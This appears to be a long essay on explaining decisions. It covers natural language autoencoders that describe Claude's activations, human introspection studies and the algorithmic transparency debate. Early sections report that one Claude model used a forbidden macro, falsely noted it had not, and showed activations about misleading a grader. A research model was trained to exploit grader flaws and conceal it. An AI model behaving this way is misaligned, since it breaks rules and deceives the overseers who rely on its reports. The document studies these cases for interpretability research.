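Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English rather than relying on the model's answers to questions about itself. An activation here is the list of numbers that the model computes for one word of the text at one layer. The system has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs describing an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the list of numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated numbers are close to the originals.

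The score is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − [ average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ] / [ average of ‖h − m‖² ]

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, m is the average of all the activations and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

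This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text before each activation. Later, they penalise the verbaliser if its writing drifts too far from the style of those summaries.

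The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

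In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, which is a stored sequence of commands, although the task instructions prohibited macros. It also added a line of code stating that it had not used one. Its written output did not mention anyone grading the work, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

Anthropic announced the method under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the technical paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is more cautious. They found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a particular king when the text only concerned his dynasty, and that more training did not make such claims less common. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also add inferences that were not in the activation. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for general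 themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several words, and confirming any conclusion by other methods.

### Identifying a state is not explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be true, false or absent without affecting the score.

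The same thing can happen with the credit table. One description might be "the applicant with high debt, late payments and a short history, whom the lender refused because of the late payments". Anyone with the table can use this to find the right row and recover the exact score of 0.80. But the explanation is wrong, because the lender would have refused this applicant even without the late payments.

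*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the summer of 2026, supports the argument with an experiment on two autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small model. One was first trained on normal summaries of the text, and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, the normal one scored 0.70 and the other 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were false. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims were correct, down from 21% before the reconstruction training began.

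The false descriptions probably worked because they still contained a few useful clues. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. Another autoencoder, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, scored 0.67.

Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. According to the same post, its claims are right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about names and 24% about details. Yet it scores 0.61 on reconstruction, lower than either Qwen autoencoder, so a high reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether a description is true.

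Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence in the other direction. Removing true claims from descriptions usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. Removing a false claim on a related topic also did more damage than removing an irrelevant one, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject, and only indirectly to whether it is true.

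Stronger evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded it, and to hide this. AI agents were better at finding the cause of the model's odd behaviour when they could read descriptions of its activations, even without access to its training data. This shows that the descriptions can contain important information that a model does not disclose. But the agents' success could be measured only because the researchers already knew the cause. Šekrst and Geld point out that no such answer is known for an ordinary model, where the advice to confirm each finding independently is hardest to follow.

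### Testing an explanation by intervention

Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by changing the internal state it describes. Their main example is a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal activity suggested that it first represented Texas and then reached the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for Texas and inserted the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the pattern played a part in the original answer.

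Interventions can even distinguish the lender's two decision trees, which make the same decisions but check debt and late payments in opposite orders. Suppose an engineer disables the third check, so that the program approves everyone who gets that far. The tree that checks debt before late payments now refuses an applicant with a short history, high debt and no late payments, while the other tree approves the same applicant.

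This kind of test also has limits. The patterns in the Dallas experiment came from a more readable substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original model. They made the change in the original model and observed its answer, which partly protects against a misleading substitute. Analyzing each question also takes a great deal of human work, and a commercial model answers an enormous number of them.

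Natural language autoencoders can make interventions easier to design. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the same way, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

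They take the second result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the state affects the choice but might be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. Their caution is reasonable, but the distinction matters more for understanding the nature of the model than for identifying the grounds of its decisions. If changing a state reliably changes who gets a loan, the state is among the grounds for the decision, whether or not it is a belief.

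Such experiments are still far from fully explaining how a large network decides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that natural language autoencoders describe what an activation contains at one point, but cannot currently show what algorithms the model uses. Anthropic used these descriptions to form hypotheses when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, then checked them by other methods. A lender could similarly use a description to decide which interventions to try, then give the applicant only the reasons that the interventions confirm.

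## How well people know the grounds of their own decisions

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether to trust people's explanations of their own decisions. A loan officer who refuses an applicant can usually say why, and most people would trust that explanation more than a language model's, because the officer made the decision and seems well placed to know the reasons for it.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, people explain a choice by thinking of causes that would plausibly lead to it, as an outsider would, even if they feel they are looking inward. Their explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be plausible, as when they dislike a stranger who has just hit them, and wrong when it isn't.

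### Stockings and a job application

In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

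Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. The outsiders never saw a file and only guessed how facts like these would affect such ratings. These are the correlations:

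| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports about their intelligence ratings were nearly perfect, but the outsiders' were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. It is widely known that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were close to worthless, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's. Singh and colleagues' condition of privileged access applies the same test to language models.

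### What group averages can show

The "true effects" in this experiment are averages. To find the effect of the spilled coffee, the researchers compared the ratings of people who had read about it with those of people who had not. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this is the wrong way to test what an individual knows. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she could not compare her rating with the one she would have given the other version. MacCoun (1983) points out in *In Search of Introspection*, a review of the dispute, that the researchers could not have found the effect from a single version either.

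Averages can also make accurate people look wrong. Suppose one loan officer adds 0.20 to the risk of applicants who live with their parents, and another subtracts 0.20. Even if both report this correctly, the average effect will be zero, and a researcher who looks only at the group will conclude that both officers imagined the influence. Similarly, in the stocking study, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence were probably telling the truth.

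In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm mocked the method with a recipe for proving that people lack self-insight. In it, the researcher deceives participants, shows each only one version of the situation, and treats their failure to name the manipulated variable as ignorance of their own minds.

When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job application data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports, they found small but statistically significant correlations, so the readers knew a little about their own judgements. Smith and Miller complained that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since both accurate and inaccurate reports seem to support it. This seems too harsh. If people consistently described their own decisions better than well-informed outsiders did, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

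Nisbett and Ross defended the original design in 1980 by arguing that "life itself has a between design". They said that people meet one warm instructor or one cold one, never two who differ only in warmth. That is true of a single encounter, but a loan officer sees hundreds of applicants and has a chance to notice patterns.

Studies that gave each person many cases had mixed results, according to MacCoun's review. Wright and Rip asked 140 American high school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges. People described their own preferences more accurately than their relatives did. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather. The women's beliefs about what influenced their mood differed greatly from the researchers' estimates, and outsiders held almost identical beliefs. In MacCoun's own experiment,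 people judged 32 descriptions of strangers and reported their reasons more accurately than chance, but thinking aloud or paying careful attention made no significant difference.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. It argues that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one without knowing that its position influenced her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants the grounds of a decision, which include every factor that produced it. An applicant whose file did badly because it was at the bottom of the pile would want to know that, even if the officer could describe each thought that went into the refusal.

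### Defending a choice they did not make

People sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made. Lund University's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes an experiment that Johansson, Hall, Sikström and Olsson published in 2005. An experimenter showed participants photographs of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand them the face they had rejected.

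The 120 participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. The researchers varied how similar the faces were and gave people two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose, according to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*. People who missed a swap then explained why they preferred the face in their hand. A British Psychological Society digest reports that the researchers found no difference in emotional engagement, detail or confidence between these explanations and those for real choices.

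Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. But later experiments found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems less reliable, so social pressure or trust probably explains part of the effect.

Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, and uses computer analysis to study the wording of people's reasons. Choice blindness avoids one weakness of the stocking experiment because it doesn't rely on group averages. It can show that an individual explanation is false, as when someone says they chose a woman for her earrings but the woman they actually chose wore none.

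The experiments are good evidence that a fluent, confident explanation may be wrong, but much weaker evidence that people are wrong about their reasons for choices they really made. The participants had been led to believe they had chosen the face in front of them, so they may have looked for things they liked about it and found some. Someone who remembers little about either face could easily do this and still know their reasons for decisions they care about.

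The explanations may also affect later preferences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that people gave higher ratings to faces they had rejected after the experimenter presented those faces as their choices. People may therefore give a false explanation of their first choice that accurately describes a later one.

### A hundred choices by each person

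Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, overcame several problems with the early experiments. Their five main studies had 1,144 participants in the United States, 723 who made choices and 421 who observed someone else's. Each of the 723 made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, enough to estimate how that person chose. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

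The full method of choosing is to add up the weighted attributes of each option, as the invented characters in the last section did, and take the option with the higher total. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody chooses this way. Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three common shortcuts, which people can combine:

- Use only one attribute and ignore the rest.
- Give the same weight to every attribute that counts at all.
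- Look only at which option is better on each attribute, and ignore by how much.

Only 40% of participants used the full method. A researcher who assumes the wrong method will estimate the wrong weights, and may then blame the participant for the mismatch.

After their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the fitted models:

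| Study | Average correlation of weights | Without people who used one attribute | Named the whole method correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The third column excludes people who used a single attribute, because they get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. They made up about half of the participants in the home studies and 15% in the film study, but excluding them lowers the averages only slightly. The correlations were also much the same without the attributes that people said they had ignored, so participants could distinguish between the factors they had used, not just identify the ones they hadn't.

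People were less successful at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% named the whole method correctly, which is clearly better than the one in six expected from random guessing, but more than half still got some part of it wrong. People who had used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. A correlation and a percentage are not directly comparable, and some of the errors may come from the fitted models, since two methods can lead to similar choices. Even so, people seem to know which attributes they weighed better than how they combined them.

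Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, but the participants achieved 0.80 and 0.86. Only three scientists predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the scientists predicted that 36% of participants would name the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

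These results support the view that there are several kinds of transparency, because a person can report the weights accurately while being mistaken about the method. A loan officer who followed the lender's rule in the credit model might truthfully list all three factors without realising that clearing only the debt may not help the applicant. Morris and colleagues did not test whether people can report a rule like this, because they used models in which each attribute contributes independently.

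### Are people observing themselves or guessing?

Accurate reports could still come from inference, as Nisbett and Wilson claimed. A participant might remember always choosing the larger home and conclude that size must have mattered. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each of the 421 observers with one of the original participants. The observers saw all of that person's choices and reported the person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, they were paid more for more accurate reports.

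For homes, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the people who had made the choices. For films it was about 0.32, compared with 0.57. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to name the whole method correctly. This counts as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, which requires a report to be more accurate than an outsider's.

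The observers did well enough, however, to show that inference can account for a good deal of accuracy, at least for homes. The participants might also have had private information that does not come from introspection, such as a memory of hating a small flat. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience of renting homes or watching films were no more accurate about their choices, and observers who resembled their partner in age, race and similar traits did no better. A better test would be to change how people choose in a way they could not predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and see whether their reports change to match.

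Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Differences in the method people used, the fit of the models and participants' understanding of the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Neither questionnaires about self-reflection and insight nor a test of reasoning predicted accuracy. So a lender could not identify the loan officers who give reliable reasons by asking them how well they know themselves.

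The experiment's conditions probably helped people recognize how they made their choices. The attributes were laid out in a table, the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and nobody had an embarrassing preference to hide. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of less explicit influences, and may not want to know about or admit to social biases.

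This also helps to reconcile their results with the stocking experiment. People think of kitchen quality as a reason for renting a home, and Morris and colleagues asked about it by name, whereas nobody thinks of an item's position on a table as a reason for choosing it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they mostly looked for influences people would miss, but they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. A loan officer may therefore be fairly good at reporting how the information on an application form influenced a decision, but poor at reporting the influence of the applicant's accent.

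### Professionals

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies of professionals who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, often with formal training. These were mostly clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers who assessed shares. The researchers estimated from the judgements how heavily each person had weighted each factor, and compared this with what the person said. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but nearly all of them also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson call this agreement almost the only evidence they could find, outside research on learning, that people's reports are accurate at all.

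Nisbett and Wilson explain the agreement by training. A clinician learns that a high score on a scale indicates severe illness, and could say so before seeing any patients. Nisbett and Wilson suggest a way to test whether professionals know anything more about their own decisions, which is to ask a stockbroker how a colleague at the next desk weighs the same factors. If that answer predicts the stockbroker's own judgements as well as the self-report does, the self-report shows no special knowledge of how the stockbroker decides. The same control would be useful at a bank, where an officer's stated reasons could come from the lending manual.

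For an applicant, a reason that comes from the manual is good enough as long as the officer follows the manual. Studies of courts suggest that officials do not always follow their rules. English magistrates, most of whom are trained volunteers, are supposed to base bail decisions on matters such as the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's ties to the community. Mandeep Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) used observations of hearings in two London courts to compare two models of these decisions. One model weighted and combined the facts of the case, as the ideal of due process suggests. The other checked a few earlier decisions, such as whether the prosecution had opposed bail or the police had held the defendant, and predicted a decision against the defendant as soon as one of these had gone against them. The second model predicted the magistrates'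 decisions better in both courts.

If the magistrates really decided this way, a magistrate who cites the seriousness of the charge may be giving a reason that had little direct effect. But a model can predict a decision without matching the reasoning behind it, as the two decision trees for the credit model show. The prosecution may also have opposed bail because the charge was serious, in which case the stated reason influenced the outcome indirectly, through the prosecution's judgement.

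American judges' decisions also depend on, or at least correlate with, defendants' facial appearance, which no judge would offer as a reason. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict from police photographs which defendants in a North Carolina county a judge would detain before trial. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in detention. They then generated artificial faces with higher and lower predicted chances of detention and asked people to describe the differences. From these descriptions, they found that judges were less likely to detain defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller faces.

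This resembles the stocking experiment, but the stakes are much higher. A judge might sincerely cite the charge and the defendant's record and leave out an influence that neither the judge nor the defendant suspects. But Ludwig and Mullainathan studied what predicts detention, not what judges know about it. Appearance may also correlate with something else the judge noticed in court, so the photographs alone cannot prove that a particular defendant's face affected the decision.

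### People and language models compared

It is tempting to compare the human results directly with those for language models. Plunkett and colleagues, one of whom is the Morris of the human study, do so when they say that their trained models report their weights about as accurately as people do. Šekrst and Geld draw a more pessimistic parallel, between models' explanations and the evidence that people's reports can diverge from the processes that govern their behaviour. Either comparison needs care, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

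| | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences | Their own | Random ones, instilled by training |
| Attributes in each choice | 9 | 5 |
| Earlier choices | 100, just before the report | Not visible during the report |
| Calculation | One correlation per person, then the average | One correlation over all characters and attributes |
| Result | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.54, or 0.74 after training on correct reports |

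The correlation between people's actual and reported weights can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose two people both give three attributes the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in their decisions. One reports them as 10, 20 and 30 on a 100-point scale, and the other as 70, 80 and 90. Each person's correlation is 1, so the average is 1. Pooling all six pairs of numbers gives a correlation of only 0.26, because the two people use the scale differently.

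Morris and colleagues also analysed all their participants together, which is closer to what Plunkett and colleagues did. The strength of the relationship was then 0.65 and 0.74 for the two home studies and 0.52 for films, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Without the people who used a single attribute, it was 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. These figures allow for differences between people and between attributes, so they are not quite equivalent to the models' correlations. But by these figures, people who weighed several attributes did about as well as GPT-4o before it was trained on correct reports, whereas the averages suggest they did much better.

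The type of preference also matters. A person who says that they prefer a good kitchen to a bad one could be right through common sense, without any self-knowledge, but nobody could guess the models' random preferences that way. The models' results for preferences that the researchers had not instilled are not clearly a fairer comparison, because there the models were reporting the tastes they attributed to somebody else.

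People also had an advantage over the models because they could remember their choices, and the paid observers' results show how much can be learned from such evidence. However, the human participants got no practice with feedback, which the models had before their best results.

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same options, fit the same set of methods to their choices and calculate the correlations in the same way. It would also ask the models how they combined the attributes, which is what people were worst at reporting. Plunkett and colleagues asked only about weights, so their results cannot show whether GPT-4o would have recognised its own shortcuts any better than people did.

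## Whether algorithms should be held to a higher standard than people

If a loan officer can be wrong about why they refused a loan, it may seem unfair to ban a neural network because nobody can fully explain it. No bank has to describe what happened in its officers' brains. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that several proposals for regulating AI contain this double standard. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions and object only to the kind of explanation some regulators have in mind, such as the "full and satisfactory explanation" that the House of Lords committee demanded.

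### Three ways to explain a decision

Their case draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" from which we can explain and predict what something does:

- From the physical stance, we treat it as matter and apply physics and chemistry.
- From the design stance, we look at what its parts are for and how they work together. A child who knows what the buttons on a video recorder are meant to do can predict what it will do, without knowing any electronics.
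- From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires.

Suppose Mary stayed home on Saturday night because she had spent too much the week before and is saving for a house. These reasons explain her decision well without describing her neurons. A full account of her brain cells would be enormous, and her friends would learn less from it.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same structure as Mary's. A judge explaining a sentence cites more beliefs than Mary does, and the stakes are higher, but the explanation is still intentional. As far as they know, nobody has required a design-level explanation from a human decision-maker, even though hunches and first impressions influence many decisions. Algorithms now do some of the same work, so their decisions should come with the same kind of explanation and no more.

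This requires explanations that serve the same purpose as human reasons, such as a list of the factors that counted most or the changes that would have altered the outcome, but it does not require a credit model to have desires. In a borrowed insurance example, a driver learns that night trips raised the estimated risk of an accident, and that doing 10% or less of the driving at night would have earned the cheapest rate. These are a feature attribution and a counterfactual explanation, so the proposal has the problems of both. Its defenders can reply that the reasons people give are often unfaithful too.

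The proposal also allows for strict rules. Under it, how strict they are should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a program decides. Parole decisions, for example, need regular independent checks, while a certificate may be enough for a program that ranks web pages.

### Why human deciders seem easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand more of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested a similar idea in experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. Participants read about one of three decisions: whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. Some read that a human expert would decide and others that an algorithm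 would. In all three cases, people who read about the expert thought they understood the process better than people who read about the algorithm did.

Another group first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know. They then rated their understanding of both lower, with a larger drop for the expert. In some cases the gap between the two ratings disappeared.

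Bonezzi and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the cause. When participants heard that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, they felt they understood the expert better, but not the algorithm. When participants thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. The researchers conclude that people assume experts think much as they do, and assume this less readily about algorithms.

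This is good evidence that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. It does not show that human decision-makers are as opaque as algorithms, because the experiments measured how well people felt they understood a process, not how well they could predict its results. People could overestimate their understanding of both and still be right that they understand humans better. Some of their confidence may be deserved, since paid observers in the experiments on choosing homes learned a fair amount about a stranger's preferences from the stranger's choices.

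### A plane crash and a faulty sensor

Defenders of a double standard have replied with what they call the argument from determination. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The plane, a Boeing 737 Max 8, had software that pushed its nose down when the nose seemed too high. The software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty.

From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is correct, but an engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know about the sensor, which is a fact about the design. Engineers can also inspect and change software far more easily than anyone can inspect and change a brain, and they are more responsible for how software turns out than anyone is for how a brain does. So if decisions should be as transparent as possible with reasonable effort, software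 should normally meet a higher standard than people.

Zerilli and colleagues can answer that investigating an accident is different from explaining a decision to the person it affects. When a human pilot crashes, investigators also look for causes other than the pilot's reasons, such as fatigue or illness. The argument's defenders similarly concede that if a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we explain the shouting by the disorder, not by a desire to insult people. Design-level explanations therefore matter for people too, though they are harder to get than for algorithms.

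That difference is important, but the crash is an imperfect example of it. Engineers wrote Boeing's software as a conventional program, so they could read its design. They would learn much less from reading the weights of a large neural network.

Other facts about a network's design are easier to find. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue that the owners of an algorithm should publish its goal, how they turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the algorithm performs. A lender could say that it wants to avoid defaults, that it counts anyone who misses three payments as a defaulter, and how often its model is wrong about each group of applicants. This is an explanation from the design stance, and the lender can give it without knowing what any individual neuron does. Zerilli and colleagues would probably not object to it, since their complaint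 is about demands to see a system's "innards".

### Networks without recognisable reasons

The second reply, the argument from proper black boxes, is about networks that are working normally. Suppose an image network looks for dogs partly by calculating this number, where each x is the colour value of one pixel:

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs seems to correspond to what the network computes. Dennett lets us attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so helps us predict its behavior. According to this argument, we therefore cannot state the network's reasons. A post-hoc method might supply something that sounds like a reason, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to what the network did. The only genuine explanation left is a design-level one, which is more than anyone asks of people.

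If nobody can get even ordinary reasons out of a system, it fails the standard that people already have to meet, so we don't need a higher one to reject it. A loan officer who could only say "I just knew" would fail too. A design-level explanation might not help, because the formula above is one and nobody understands it.

The argument also applies less well to decisions about credit than to decisions about photographs. The inputs to a credit decision, such as debts and late payments, have ordinary names, so a lender can say which change would have reversed a refusal even if nobody can describe the steps between the inputs and the decision. Researchers can also now describe in words many of the parts inside neural networks, so a network that has no recognisable reasons today may have them later.

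In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations do not give a model's reasons. On some views, a person's reasons are states that lead to an action and include an attitude about what is worth doing. On others, giving a person's reasons means showing what seemed good about the decision from their point of view. Graff argues that black-box models fit neither account, and that talk of their "reasons" may lead users to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

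Part of this dispute is only about whether to use the word "reason" or "cause". "A longer credit history would have got you the loan" is equally useful to an applicant under either name. But the distinction matters if the applicant then asks why the bank cares about credit history. A loan officer who cites a short history can usually answer, while Shapley values contain nothing that would help.

### Causes and justifications

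Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action and so help to justify it. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, knowing that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

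Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so, and that we should ask for justifications instead. American appeals courts already do much the same when they review whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are sound, rather than what the judge was actually thinking. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* likewise holds that an institution's justifying reasons matter in law, not the personal motives of its staff. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable, justifiable model that nobody can explain, just as they have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works.

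A justification is the right response to some complaints. The SCHUFA customer in Hesse who asked what a flat had to do with their finances needed one. A patient low on the kidney waiting list may also care more about whether the order is fair than about how a program calculated it.

But a justification is not enough when the law forbids deciding for certain reasons. Suppose an officer refuses a woman's application because of her religion and records her debts as the reason. Her debts might justify a refusal, but the officer has still discriminated against her. Babic and colleagues allow an exception of this kind for a judge who took a bribe. American rules on credit notices also require lenders to state the factors they actually considered.

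Explanations of single decisions do not reliably reveal discrimination either. Loi and colleagues point out that a model with no information about ethnicity may still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes. No counterfactual explanation would mention ethnicity, and the problem would show up only in the pattern across many decisions. A justification, the grounds for one refusal and the error rates for each group are different kinds of information, which favours the view that there are several kinds of transparency.

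Human reasons also commit the person who gives them. A loan officer who tells an applicant that the credit history was too short is under some pressure to treat the next short history the same way, since colleagues can object if she does not. Philosophers call this "mindshaping". Even a reason that was false of the first decision can become true of later ones, much as people in the choice blindness experiments came to prefer faces they had been tricked into defending. A separate program that explains a network normally has no such effect on it, so if the program wrongly gives age as the reason for a prediction, the network will not start to use age.

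This is an advantage, but it does not help the first applicant, and it depends on someone noticing when an officer is inconsistent. A lender can also make commitments about its model, such as a promise to review any refusal that conflicts with the reasons it has given.

People may want more than information from a human decider. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that deciders owe people a duty of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates it. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that when someone faces life in prison, a person who appreciates what that means should make and communicate the decision, even if an AI would reach the same conclusion as human experts. If this is right, no explanation of the AI could make up for the missing human. The argument is much weaker for a decision about a phone contract. *No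 right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025), as summarised by the research group MINT, argues that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### Mistakes that people would not make

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. People can tolerate one another's hidden thought processes because these evolved slowly, are similar in everyone and are fairly safe. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different goals. As an extreme example, Hill cites other writers' fear that an AI might follow its instructions in a strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. No human would decide to do that, however little we know about human brains. An AI that could also give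 plausible reasons for its decisions would only be better at hiding the danger.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a case in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the motorway. Tired human drivers make many mistakes too, but other drivers are used to these mistakes and traffic rules allow for them.

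Hill probably exaggerates how uniform people are. The participants who chose homes and films used different methods, and some knew their own weights far better than others did. The argument also applies much more to some systems than to others. A small credit model that only outputs a risk score, for example, has few ways to surprise anyone. Still, as Hill points out, a standard based only on the stakes ignores how well we can anticipate the errors of a particular kind of decider. Hill says we should not entrust decisions to a new kind of human either if their hidden thinking were as varied and unpredictable, so the argument is not a prejudice against machines.

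### Accuracy and the people who use it

Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are "inscrutable yet more accurate" than people may harm society. The philosopher Alex London similarly argues that doctors often use effective treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients may suffer if a hospital chooses a less accurate program because it is easier to explain.

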